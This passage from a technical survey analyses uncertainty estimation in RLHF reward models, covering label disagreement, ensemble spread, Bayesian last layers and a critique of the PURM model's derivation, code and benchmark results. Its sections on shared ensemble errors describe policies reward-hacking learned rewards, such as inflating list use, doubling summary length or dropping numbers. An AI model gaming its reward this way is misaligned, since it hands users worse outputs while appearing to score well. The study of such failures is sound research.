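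The proof treats each threshold label as a judgement on a fresh draw of the response's reward. In their experiments, Fang and colleagues instead made the labels by comparing a score from another reward model or a judge with two fixed cutoffs. A response with one fixed score gets the same threshold labels every time, so the labels contain no disagreement between people. They anchor the reward scale, but any spread a model learns from them partly reflects how hard the score is to predict from the text. Asking several people whether an answer is acceptable, and whether it is excellent, would come closer to what the theorem requires.

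### What similar prompts can add

A reward model uses one network to compute the mean and width of each response's reward distribution from the text, so what it learns from one prompt affects its estimates on others. This sharing could in principle make up for the missing comparisons. Suppose a rude reply beats an unremarkable one 12% of the time across thousands of ordinary prompts, but 28% of the time on religious topics. The network could account for the difference by giving replies on religious topics wider distributions.

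The network could also learn that rudeness lowers the mean reward less on religious topics, since it reads the prompt and can set a different mean gap for each one. This explanation is always possible when every prompt has only two responses. Whatever means and widths produced the labels, rewards with no width can give the same probability for every pair if the gap for each prompt is set to match. Which explanation the network learns then depends on its architecture, starting weights and loss penalties. Sharing parameters separates width from mean only to the extent that the designers have ruled out one explanation in advance, for example by requiring rudeness to lower the reward equally on every topic.

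For plain rewards, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) measures how much the training pairs constrain predictions on new ones. For any two reward functions the model could represent, it divides the difference between their reward gaps on the training pairs by the difference between the functions on the responses of interest. The lowest such ratio is the data's connectivity. If it is close to zero, two functions can agree on every training comparison and still rank new answers differently.

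To test the connectivity measure on real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained four linear reward layers on top of a frozen Llama 3.1 model, each on 10,000 pairs from a different dataset. They tested all four on pairs from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback. Safety comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF had the lowest connectivity (0.85 × 10⁻⁴), and the model trained on them picked the better answer 75% of the time. SHP, a more general dataset, had a connectivity of 15.1 × 10⁻⁴, and the model trained on it reached 78%. The model trained on UltraFeedback itself reached 82%, although that dataset's connectivity was only 9.0 × 10⁻⁴. The team attributes this to UltraFeedback's larger reward gaps.

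So what a reward model learns on some prompts does carry over to others, though unevenly, and four datasets are too few to show how reliable the pattern is. The experiment also used models that give each response a single score. A model that can vary the width of each score distribution as well as its mean has more ways to fit the training pairs equally well while making different predictions elsewhere, so the ambiguity can only grow.

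### When choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model

Many reward models assume that rewards are fixed, even where the data contradicts this. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. Minimizing the loss therefore means finding the fixed rewards whose predictions are closest to the true probabilities by this measure, whether or not any fixed rewards match them exactly.

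If the three pairs in the grieving-user example have equal amounts of data, the best-fitting fixed rewards predict that the bland reply beats the devout one 56% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. They also predict that the bland reply beats the rude one 82% of the time instead of 88%, and that the devout reply beats it 78% of the time instead of 72%. The model turns some of the disagreement about the devout reply into a lower reward for it. When every pair appears equally often, the fitted rewards rank responses by their average win rate, a rule known as the Borda count.

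Pukdee and colleagues also find that the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, with a fixed reward for each response, if separate processes independently produce the preferred and rejected responses to each prompt. A response's reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among the preferred responses to its frequency among the rejected ones. The condition fails when, for instance, a writer makes the preferred response by editing the rejected one.

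In a simulation with 16 items, more data did not repair a misfit. The team trained the same kind of model on choices that followed Bradley–Terry and on choices that didn't. After 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points in the first case and 6.6 in the second. The learned rewards were close to the same target in both cases, so the rewards alone would not have shown which model was wrong. This error doesn't fit well as either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. It comes from the model's assumptions rather than from randomness in the labels, and an ensemble whose members all make the same assumption won't reveal it through disagreement.

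### What a second label settles

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, use an X-ray example to explain the limits of single labels. A model gives a large group of scans a 50% chance of needing a cast and can't distinguish the scans within the group. Every scan might be ambiguous, so that doctors would split evenly on each one, or half the scans might clearly need a cast while the other half clearly don't. With one label per scan, both cases produce an even mixture of yes and no, so no amount of such data can tell them apart.

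We can tell the two possibilities apart by having a second doctor independently read each scan. The two doctors will disagree about half the time if every scan is ambiguous, and never if every scan is clear-cut. The same holds when two different people label each preference pair, so two labels per pair provide information about ambiguity that one label on each of twice as many pairs does not.

Johnson and colleagues turned this idea into a training method. They train a model to predict two independent labels for each input and let it see the first when it predicts the second. A model that already knows the true probability gains nothing from looking. For a given label, they calculate

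epistemic variance = p(label) × [p(same label again, having seen it once) − p(label)].

Suppose a model predicts a 50% probability that a labeller prefers answer A. If its prediction for a second labeller is still 50% given that the first chose A, the true preference probabilities of the pairs it can't distinguish have zero variance, so each labeller is equally likely to choose either answer. If its prediction rises to 90%, the variance is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the true probabilities vary widely around 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.45.

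Johnson and colleagues prove that a model gives the correct variance if and only if its predictions for pairs of labels match the observed frequencies. They note that it is generally impossible to tell from single labels how close a model is to the true probabilities without making assumptions about those probabilities. They tested their method on ambiguous images, synthetic language tasks and navigation in a grid world, where it estimated epistemic uncertainty better than existing techniques. They did not test it on preference labels.

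Ahdritz and colleagues prove a related guarantee for any number of labels per input. If a model's predicted mixtures of probabilities match the real ones, its aleatoric estimate is correct on average over all inputs that receive the same prediction, with no assumption about how the data arose. Two labels per input are enough for a decomposition based on squared probabilities, like the variance formula above, but one based on entropy can need more. In both earlier examples of a 30% disagreement rate, the average aleatoric variance is 0.15. The average entropy is 0.69 bits when every pair splits people about 82 to 18 and 0.60 bits when the dataset mixes even splits with unanimous pairs, but two labels per pair are not enough to detect this difference.

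These guarantees apply to averages over data similar to the data with repeated labels. They don't identify which pair is contested within a group that the model can't tell apart, and they don't cover unfamiliar kinds of prompts. In this work, epistemic uncertainty also means variation that a model fails to distinguish, either because it has seen too little data or is too simple.

Repeated labels from different people still don't show why they disagree. In the workshop paper *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that a 50–50 split in anonymous forced choices is compatible with three situations: each person chooses at random, half the population always chooses A and the other half always chooses B, or everyone sees a tie and guesses because the form has no tie option. Since all three produce the same labels, no test on such labels can tell them apart.

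Asking the same person twice measures the lasting split. If D_diff is the chance that two different people disagree and D_same the chance that one person contradicts themselves, Saravanan and colleagues show that

D_diff − D_same = τ/2,

where τ runs from 0, for no lasting difference between people, to 1, for a population divided into two fixed and equal camps. If two people disagree on 45% of occasions and one person contradicts themselves on 32%, then τ is 0.26, and most of the disagreement comes from people's own inconsistency. Letting people decline to choose measures the remaining quantity, the share of hidden ties. A developer needs both measurements to decide whether to average the disagreement away, to personalise answers or to ask for more information.

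The mathematics is simple and convincing, but it treats a person's two judgements as independent given their tastes, so someone who remembers their earlier choice would look more consistent than they are. The paper's evidence is also entirely synthetic. Its worst-case bounds are too demanding for a single pair, since they require about 61,000 anonymous labels and 15,000 repeated judgements to determine, with 95% confidence, which side of a cut-off τ lies on when the two differ by 0.1. The simulations needed only 512 anonymous labels and at most 64 repeats per question, but anyone applying the method to real data would still have to pool similar pairs, and would then depend again on the model to recognise which pairs are similar.

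### Whether two kinds of uncertainty are enough

Some researchers object to dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic at all. Their most basic point, which also applies to hidden context, is that what counts as irreducible depends on the model's inputs. A model given each labeller's past choices might predict nearly every vote on the devout reply, so the pair itself doesn't make the uncertainty aleatoric.

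*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) adds that whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on the kind of data one can collect. The paper constructs a case with no randomness in which no amount of the kind of data the model meets in use reduces the uncertainty, but a single observation of another kind removes it. Preference data contains natural examples. A pair may split 50–50 because people disagree about it or because they are indifferent. If a developer doesn't know which, the uncertainty is epistemic, but more anonymous choices would not reduce it. Asking the same few people again would resolve it. The coin definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that shrinks with more data, therefore has to specify which data.

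The entropy formula has problems too. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a 2023 result that the formula's epistemic term isn't largest under complete ignorance. If someone considers every preference probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, the term is only 0.28 bits, less than the 0.42 bits for the five models in the table. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the models are certain of one answer and half are certain of the other. The paper prefers the variance formula, which it says avoids such problems. With two possible labels, though, the variance formula also gives complete ignorance only a third of the maximum value, 0.083 out of 0.25, so neither formula directly measures how little a model knows.

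Epistemic and aleatoric estimates also overlap in practice. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes tests in which the two kinds of estimator did about as well as each other at both predicting disagreement among human annotators and detecting unfamiliar inputs. A reward model's "epistemic" score could therefore rise on both contested and unfamiliar pairs without distinguishing between them.

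*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), by Bickford Smith and colleagues, attributes much of the confusion to researchers using the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different things, including the spread of the data, the quality of a model's predictions and the uncertainty that new data would remove. The paper instead defines uncertainty in terms of a decision. As *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) summarises the proposal, a model's uncertainty is the expected loss of the best action under its beliefs, and the epistemic part is the expected reduction in that loss from collecting more data in a specified way.

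Under this definition, a prediction's uncertainty has no single correct division into reducible and irreducible parts, but the definition suits preference modelling, where developers have to choose which labels to buy. When people are evenly split on a heavily labelled pair, another anonymous label is expected to add almost no information. If the disagreement comes from two fixed camps, knowing which camp a user belongs to would make their choice predictable, a gain of one full bit. If everyone chooses at random, knowing who the user is would add nothing. An uncertainty score trained on single anonymous choices has to be the same in both cases, unless the model can distinguish them from the text of the pairs.

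## What the spread of a reward-model ensemble measures

Most researchers estimate the uncertainty of a learned reward with an ensemble, a group of reward models trained on the same preference data. If the models assign similar rewards to a response, researchers treat the reward as reliable. The ensemble spread, the standard deviation of those rewards, mainly reflects how well the training data determine the reward. It doesn't estimate how much people disagree, although disagreement can raise or lower it when labels are scarce.

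### Computing the spread

If K members give a response the rewards r_1 to r_K, the ensemble's reward and its spread are

r̄ = (1/K) Σ r_k

u = √[ Σ (r_k − r̄)² / (K − 1) ].

If five members give rewards of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, their mean r̄ is 1.0 and their spread u, the standard deviation, is 0.32. *RewardUQ* uses these to form a confidence interval, r̄ ± βu, where the developer chooses β. With only five members, the calculated spread would typically be off by about a third, even if the rewards followed a bell curve.

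The members have to differ in some way, or the spread would always be zero. The usual methods trade variety against cost.

| Method | What differs between members | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Full models | Random weights in the new output layer, the order of the training data and sometimes the sample of pairs | The pretrained language model they start from |
| Small heads | The starting weights of a small network that computes the reward | The whole language model |
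| LoRA adapters | A small set of trainable weights added to each layer, plus an output layer | The original weights of the language model |
| Dropout | Which parts of the model's internal representation are randomly set to zero | All the weights |

Small heads take little compute because one frozen language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and only the heads need training. In *RewardUQ*, each head's loss includes a term that pulls its weights towards their random starting values, so the heads keep differing wherever the data don't force them to agree. The dropout method in the same comparison starts from a language model trained directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. Its reward is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model.

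A Bayesian last layer produces a spread from a single model. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding z, written r = θ′z, and the method starts by assuming that each weight in θ comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. Training makes some weights more plausible than others. The exact distribution of plausible weights has no simple formula, so the Laplace approximation replaces it with a bell curve centred on the best-fitting weights. The width of that curve depends on how steeply the loss rises on either side of them, which the matrix H records:

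H = Σ p(1 − p) (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)′ + λI

u = √(z′H⁻¹z).

The sum runs over the training pairs, z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses, p is the predicted preference probability, and I is the identity matrix. Each pair adds to H in the direction in which its two responses differ. If many training pairs differ in politeness, H is large in that direction, its inverse is small, and the model estimates the value of politeness precisely. A response with features on which no training pair differs keeps the wide spread that the method assumed at the start.

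### Evenly split pairs

If 10,000 people label one pair and split 50–50, the best-fitting reward gap is zero. Every ensemble member then learns a gap close to zero, whatever its random seed, so the spread of the gaps is also close to zero. The Bayesian spread shrinks too, because every label on the pair adds to H. Both methods therefore give low uncertainty about the reward gap, even though the next label is unpredictable.

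The annotators' disagreement appears in the predicted preference probability, which is about 0.5 for every member. Some recent work therefore uses both this prediction and the spread between members. *AERO* (2026), a method for choosing which comparisons to label, uses the average entropy of the members' predictions as a proxy for label ambiguity and treats disagreement between members as epistemic uncertainty. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) studied models that score the individual steps of a solution and found that prediction entropy and ensemble disagreement complemented each other, which suggests that they measure different things.

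The entropy has to be computed for each member separately, because averaging their predictions first mixes in their disagreement. For the five disagreeing models in the previous section's table, the average entropy was 0.58 bits, but the entropy of the average prediction was 1 bit. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* links the difference to what the developer plans to deploy. If the developer will deploy one of the five models without knowing which is best, the 0.42-bit difference is uncertainty about which model to choose. Deploying the average removes that choice, and the standard formula then counts the whole bit as randomness in the labels.

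### Ten labels

Real datasets have few labels for each kind of comparison, and then label noise does affect the spread. Suppose that n people label a pair with a true preference probability p. The observed share has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). A small change in the reward gap changes the predicted probability by p(1 − p) times as much, so the standard error of the gap is the standard error of the share divided by p(1 − p):

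standard error of the gap = 1/√(n p(1 − p)).

| True preference probability | True gap | Error of the gap, 10 labels | Error of the probability, 10 labels | Error of the gap, 1,000 labels | Error of the probability, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.016 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.014 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.009 |

As disagreement increases from a 90–10 split to 50–50, the error in the estimated reward gap falls by 40%, while the error in the estimated preference probability rises by two thirds. The ensemble's spread would therefore tend to be smallest on the most divisive pairs if researchers calculate it from rewards, and largest on those pairs if they calculate it from probabilities. Both spreads shrink towards zero as labels accumulate, which a measure of the noise itself wouldn't do.

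The two scales behave differently because the logistic curve is flat at high probabilities. When the number of people in ten who prefer A rises from five to six, the best-fitting gap rises from 0 to 0.41. When it rises from eight to nine, the gap rises from 1.39 to 2.20, and if all ten prefer A, the gap is infinite. Ten labellers are unanimous 35% of the time when the true probability is 0.9, so 1.05 is only an approximation. After a unanimous vote, the gap stays finite only because something else limits it, such as a penalty on large weights, early stopping or the influence of similar pairs.

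Whether an ensemble reproduces these errors depends on what varies between its members during training. If each member trains on its own random resample of the labels (bagging), one may see seven votes for A and another four, and the spread of their gaps roughly matches the standard error. If all the members train on the same ten labels with different seeds, they all fit the same nine-to-one split. They would all end up near a gap of 2.20, and any remaining spread would come from the starting weights and the order of the data.

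The Bayesian formula gives the right errors in this simple case. Suppose the two embeddings differ by 1 in a single feature and λ is tiny. Ten labels then make H about 10p(1 − p), and the spread of the gap is 0.63 at p = 0.5 and 1.05 at p = 0.9. *RewardUQ* leaves out the factor p(1 − p), as earlier work did, because it changes whenever the model does and recalculating the whole sum takes a lot of computation. Without it, the spread is 0.32 in both cases. The simplified H depends only on which comparisons people made and how many, not on what they chose. Reversing every label leaves it unchanged, since swapping z⁺ and z⁻ doesn't change their product. The developer can correct the overall scale through β, but no choice of β makes the spread depend on how much people disagree.

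### Arbitrary constants

Ensemble members can add different constants to their rewards for the same prompt, so their rewards can differ even when they predict the same preferences. These differences can greatly widen the bounds that *RewardUQ* places on preference probabilities, which compare the lowest plausible reward of one response with the highest plausible reward of the other. In the earlier example, one model scored a pair of answers 1 and 0, and another scored them 6 and 5. With β = 1, the bounds run from 0.002 to 0.9997, although both models predict 0.73. After centring, both bounds are 0.73.

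Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pointed out this problem in *Helping or Herding?* and added the centring term that *RewardUQ* later adopted. They noted that the median or minimum of the members' rewards is meaningless without it. Another solution is to take the standard deviation of the members' reward gaps between two responses, since the constants cancel. That works for deciding which pairs to label, but policy training usually needs a reward for each single response.

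The Bayesian spread has a similar fault. Features that both responses share, such as the topic of the prompt, cancel in z⁺ − z⁻, so H never grows in those directions. If λ is 1 and a response has a shared feature of size 1, the spread of its reward stays at 1 or more even after a million comparisons, while the spread of the difference between the two responses' rewards may be tiny.

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same dataset with the same settings. The models gave widely varying scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. Labellers have little to dispute in such an answer, so their disagreement is unlikely to be the cause of the variation. Banerjee et al. attribute it to limited data and the randomness of training, which is plausible, but scores for a single response can't show how much of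 the variation would remain in the differences between responses' scores.

### Errors that all the members share

An ensemble can only reveal errors that its members make differently. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built bagged ensembles from small language models of 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters and trained them on people's choices between summaries. At each step, they used the ensemble to select the most informative-looking of 16 random comparisons and trained it on the human label for that one, until it had 4,096 labels. Selecting the comparisons where the members' predictions varied most, or those with predictions closest to 50–50, did no better than selecting at random. The suspected reason, already in 2022, was that the members made too many of the same errors.

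To find out why, they needed data with a known amount of noise. They trained an "oracle" reward model on all the human labels, then trained ensembles on labels drawn at random from the oracle's predicted probabilities. Since they now knew the right probability for every pair, they could measure the ensemble's error using the Kullback–Leibler divergence and check whether the members varied more on pairs with larger errors. The rank correlation between spread and error, which is 1 for a perfect match in ordering and 0 for none, was 0.25 with three members and reached 0.36 with 42. The ensemble's predictions were well calibrated overall, but its spread gave little indication of where they were wrong.

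Gleave and Irving suspected that the correlation was weak because members fine-tuned from a single pretrained model are too similar, and suggested pretraining several, but they didn't test that explanation. The choice of error measure may also explain part of the weak correlation. With n labels on an isolated pair, the expected Kullback–Leibler error is roughly 1/(2n) whether people split 50–50 or 90–10, but the variance of the predicted probability is nearly three times as large in the 50–50 case. Label noise therefore changes the uncertainty score without changing the expected error it is supposed to track. A model can also be unsure and right by luck, so even an ideal score's correlation with error would be well below 1.

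To test the effect of pretraining, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each version five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. These models performed similarly on familiar data. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, they picked the preferred summary 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points across models.

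Their differences emerged when the team used them to choose among new answers. When picking the best of 16 summaries, two of the largest models agreed 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 40% of the time if they didn't. The team also had each model choose the best of 64 summaries and had the other models score that choice. The average reward was 2.88 from the model that made the choice, 2.63 from models that shared its pretraining and 2.35 from models that didn't. Comparing only models with the same pretraining would therefore have revealed less than half of the overestimate that the independently pretrained models exposed.

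Ensembles of independently pretrained models also chose better answers. On the summarisation task, a larger reward model scored the ensemble's choice from 64 candidates higher than an ordinary summary 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared pretraining and 85.3% for single models. Subtracting the spread from the mean made little difference (89.5%), so most of the gain came from averaging.

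Even separate pretraining didn't remove the errors that all the members had learned from the same preference data. In the helpfulness task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data were lists, but lists made up about half of the policy's answers after training against the ensemble. In another task, summaries doubled in length. In a third, where the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and dropped the numbers. The members all scored these changes as improvements, so the spread didn't reveal the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where a policy tends to move during training.

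Methods that treat the spread as a measure of all the error have the same weakness. Banerjee and colleagues prove that a policy that accounts for the spread is less likely than an ordinary one to perform worse than the reference policy. Their proof assumes that each estimated reward equals the true reward plus an independent random error with a mean of zero. That assumption fails if every ensemble member has learned to prefer lists, because averaging doesn't cancel the shared preference.

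### Ensembles trained on noisy labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) deliberately added label noise in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, in place of people, to label pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. They then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models, which differed only in their random seeds, once on these labels and once with 25% of them reversed. Two independent labellers with that error rate would agree 62.5% of the time, near the bottom of the usual range for people.

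At the start of policy training, the variance between ensemble members was much higher for the ensemble trained on noisy labels. That variance then grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the objective was only the average reward, but rose by only about 20% when the objective also penalised the variance. Without noise, the variance started low and almost tripled under the average reward alone.

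The finite-data argument explains why the spread rose with label noise, even though the spread doesn't measure that noise directly. The large model's preference on each pair was fixed, so reversing 25% of the labels made the preference probability for its preferred answer 0.75 on every pair. With unlimited data, all five members would learn a reward gap of log 3, about 1.1, and agree. With limited data, the noise matters because each label carries only 0.19 bits of information about which answer is better, compared with 1 bit for a clean label. The noisy ensemble had effectively learned from much less data, so its spread was higher. Some of the variance may also have come from arbitrary constants in the members' rewards, since the paper describes training with the ordinary comparison loss.

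The experiment can't show whether the spread identifies contested pairs, because every pair was equally likely to have its label reversed. But it shows that ensembles are more useful when labels are noisy. The team used the reward models to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers. Without label noise, the ensembles' final choices scored up to about 30% better than those of single models, and with noise they scored up to about 75% better. The benefits were similar when the team repeated the main comparison with 35% of labels reversed. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human labels and evaluated a wider range of failures, were less optimistic about whether ensembles can stop reward hacking.

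*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) trained five models on about 90,000 relabelled comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset and sorted new pairs by the variance of the models' predictions. Accuracy fell steadily from 92.0% in the tenth of pairs with the lowest variance to 59.4% in the tenth with the highest. A random error had higher variance than a random correct prediction 67% of the time, so variance was a moderately good guide to mistakes. But the labels came from a synthetic oracle, so the test can't show how the variance behaves when people disagree.

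*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a more direct test, for image classifiers instead of reward models. It replaces between 10% and 50% of the training labels at random and calculates how much the epistemic estimate rises for each 1% rise in the aleatoric estimate. Even a good epistemic estimate should rise a little when the amount of data is fixed, because noisier labels leave more to learn. More data should bring it down again.

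### Whether missing the noise is a defect

If rewards are fixed, the spread should leave out label noise. Developers also need it to for some purposes, such as choosing which pairs to label. Gleave and Irving suspected that choosing the pairs with predictions closest to 50–50 had failed because label noise varied greatly between pairs and obscured the uncertainty that more data could remove. A spread that included the noise would have the same problem.

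The spread is the wrong quantity for a developer who wants to avoid answers that divide people, and a larger ensemble won't help. Banerjee and colleagues use a training rule that keeps the policy closer to the reference policy on responses with a high variance σ². In one experiment, σ² is the variance of ten reward models' scores, so the policy is cautious where the reward models are poorly trained. In others, a language model plays the part of a diverse population and gives each text a range of scores, wider if people are likely to disagree. There, σ² is calculated from the width of that range, so the policy is cautious where opinion is divided. Because the same formula produces both kinds of caution, they are easy to confuse, and a developer should choose between them deliberately.

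Sun and colleagues complain that existing methods miss the noise in preference data. This is true of ensemble spread, but it isn't a malfunction, because the spread is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty. They also complain that the methods lack theory, which applies to some more than others. The Laplace approximation follows from stated assumptions, at least until its users drop the factor p(1 − p), and bagging approximates the error that comes from having a limited sample of labels. An ensemble whose members differ only in their seeds has no comparable justification, since its spread depends on how far apart training happens to leave the members. The more serious fault is that the spread can understate epistemic uncertainty, because it is small when all the members learn the same mistake.

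## The Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model and its tests

The spread of an ensemble's predictions doesn't capture label noise. Sun and colleagues aimed to capture it with the Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model (PURM), a single model that predicts a normal distribution of rewards for each response. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) groups PURM with other distributional reward models, including the Bayesian last layer. PURM ranks answers about as well as competing models. The evidence for its uncertainty score is weaker, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model could pass the main test if every response's reward distribution had the same width.

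### The model

PURM's last layer returns two numbers instead of the usual one: the mean μ of the reward distribution and the logarithm of its standard deviation σ. Predicting the logarithm keeps σ positive even when the output is negative. For example, an output of −0.7 gives a σ of e^(−0.7), or about 0.5.

As described earlier, the model predicts a preference by averaging the Bradley–Terry probability over the rewards that the two responses might have. The difference between two independent bell curves is itself a bell curve, so the model only needs to average over the gap z:

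P(A preferred to B) = average of σ(z), where z has mean μ_A − μ_B and standard deviation σ_z = √(σ_A² + σ_B²).

Here σ(z) is the logistic function, and σ_A, σ_B and σ_z are standard deviations. When σ_A and σ_B are both zero, this is the Bradley–Terry model. With a mean gap of 1 and a σ_z of 2, the preference probability is 0.65, compared with 0.73 under Bradley–Terry.

The average has no simple formula, so Sun and colleagues estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling, averaging over random draws. They draw 1,000 values of ε from a standard bell curve and compute z = μ_z + σ_z ε for each, where μ_z is the mean gap and σ_z is the width of the distribution. This is called the reparameterisation trick. All the randomness is in ε, which doesn't depend on the model, so the training algorithm can calculate how each z would change with the mean or the width, and adjust both. The method needs no extra labels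 or second training stage, and the change to the reward model takes fewer than ten lines of code.

### How the width is supposed to learn the noise

The labels don't specify how wide each curve should be, but Sun and colleagues argue that fitting them produces the right widths. If the model already favours the response that the labeller chose, a wider curve pulls the predicted probability down towards 0.5 and increases the loss, so training narrows the curve. If the model favours the other response, a wider curve pulls the probability up towards 0.5 and reduces the loss, so training widens the curve. The variance should therefore fall on pairs where the model's ranking matches the label and rise on pairs where it doesn't.

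This is correct as long as the mean gap stays fixed, but training changes the gap too. Widening the curve can never raise the chosen response's probability above 0.5, whereas changing the gap can. Suppose 73 of 100 labellers choose A. Once the model predicts 0.73, the 73 labels that push the curve to narrow exactly offset the 27 that push it to widen. Any width can give that prediction with a suitable mean gap, for the reason given earlier about single choices. The argument explains which way a mistake pushes the width during training, but it doesn't establish that the final width measures disagreement.

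The code printed in the paper's appendix has a further problem. The formula in the text averages the probabilities and then takes the logarithm, but the code takes the logarithm for each draw and then averages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, shows that the logistic loss −log σ(z) equals log(1 + e^(−z)). This curve bends upwards everywhere, so the average loss in the code always rises when z is more spread out around the same mean. The table gives the loss on one pair under each version.

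| Mean gap | No width | σ_z = 2, formula in the text | σ_z = 2, printed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in favour of the chosen response | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| 1 in favour of the rejected response | 1.31 | 1.04 | 1.64 |

Under the formula in the text, a wider curve reduces the loss when the model is wrong, as Sun and colleagues say. Under the printed code, a wider curve increases the loss whether the model is right or wrong, so the best width is zero whatever the labels are. The push towards zero width is strongest when the mean gap is near zero. For curves of the same small width, it is about 14 times stronger at a gap of 0 than at a gap of 4. The code would therefore narrow the curves fastest for evenly split pairs, which should end up with the widest curves.

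These conclusions follow mathematically from the code listing, but the experiments may have used different code. If they used the formula in the text instead, only the earlier objection applies.

### The overlap score

Sun and colleagues don't use the standard deviation σ as the uncertainty score because "higher variance does not necessarily imply higher uncertainty". The standard deviation matters only relative to the distances between rewards. For example, a response with a standard deviation of 1 is hard to rank against neighbours whose means are 1 away, while one with a standard deviation of 10 is easy to rank if its neighbours are 10,000 away.

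They therefore measure how much reward distributions overlap, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient. For two distributions p and q, it is the integral of √(p(x)q(x)) over all rewards x. It equals 1 when the distributions are identical and approaches 0 when they hardly overlap. For two bell curves, it works out as

BC = √(2σ_Aσ_B / (σ_A² + σ_B²)) · exp(−(μ_A − μ_B)² / (4(σ_A² + σ_B²))).

The derivation is short when both curves have the same width σ. Multiplying them adds their exponents, which contain (x − μ_A)² + (x − μ_B)². If m is the midpoint between the means and d is the distance between them, this sum equals 2(x − m)² + d²/2. Taking the square root of the product therefore gives a bell curve centred on m, multiplied by exp(−d²/(8σ²)). The area under the bell curve is 1, so

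BC = exp(−d²/(8σ²)).

If the means are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 1, the coefficient is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. Doubling both standard deviations raises it to 0.88, and doubling the distance between the means instead lowers it to 0.14.

A response's overlap score is its average overlap coefficient with many other responses, including answers to other prompts. The score doesn't always rise as the response's own reward distribution gets wider.

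| Standard deviation of the response | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

As the curve gets very wide, it becomes so flat that its overlap with the narrow one falls again. A response that the model is extremely unsure about can therefore get a lower uncertainty score than one whose curve has an ordinary width.

A response whose mean is far from all the others also gets a low score. If every response has a standard deviation of 1, one with a mean 6 points above the rest has an overlap of about 0.01 with each of them, so its reward counts as highly reliable. If the model gave it that reward by mistake, the overlap score would not reveal the error. Sun and colleagues don't discuss either property, though both follow from their formula.

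### Accuracy

Sun and colleagues built their reward models on Llama 3.1 and trained them on four public datasets: Chatbot Arena votes, human preferences from AlpacaFarm, HelpSteer2 and PKU-SafeRLHF. They compared PURM with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, an ensemble of five such models, and the two models they criticise in the paper, the multi-head model and the one trained on artificial extra pairs. The table shows the RewardBench results for PURM, the Bradley–Terry model and the ensemble. The loss is the average negative log of the probability the model gave to the better response, so lower is better.

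| Category | Bradley–Terry: accuracy, loss | Ensemble: accuracy, loss | PURM: accuracy, loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.0%, 0.180 | 95.5%, 0.168 | 96.1%, 0.151 |
| Chat Hard | 48.8%, 1.040 | 50.7%, 1.028 | 50.2%, 1.020 |
| Safety | 75.3%, 0.519 | 78.5%, 0.473 | 76.8%, 0.507 |
| Reasoning | 93.8%, 0.383 | 96.4%, 0.358 | 96.2%, 0.354 |

A later version of the paper gives overall accuracies of 84.2% for PURM, 82.9% for the Bradley–Terry model and 84.8% for the ensemble. PURM beat the Bradley–Terry model in every category on both measures. The ensemble was more accurate than PURM in three of the four categories, but it needs five separately trained models. Of the models compared, the one trained on extra pairs was the most accurate on Chat (97.5%) and Safety (83.3%) and the least accurate on Reasoning (86.1%).

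The results support the claim that predicting a width doesn't harm accuracy, but they don't show that it helps, because the differences are small and the paper has no error bars. In the Chat category, PURM beats the Bradley–Terry model by four pairs out of 358. If accuracy varies between random seeds as much as Eisenstein and colleagues found, a difference of 1.3 points between two single runs wouldn't be surprising.

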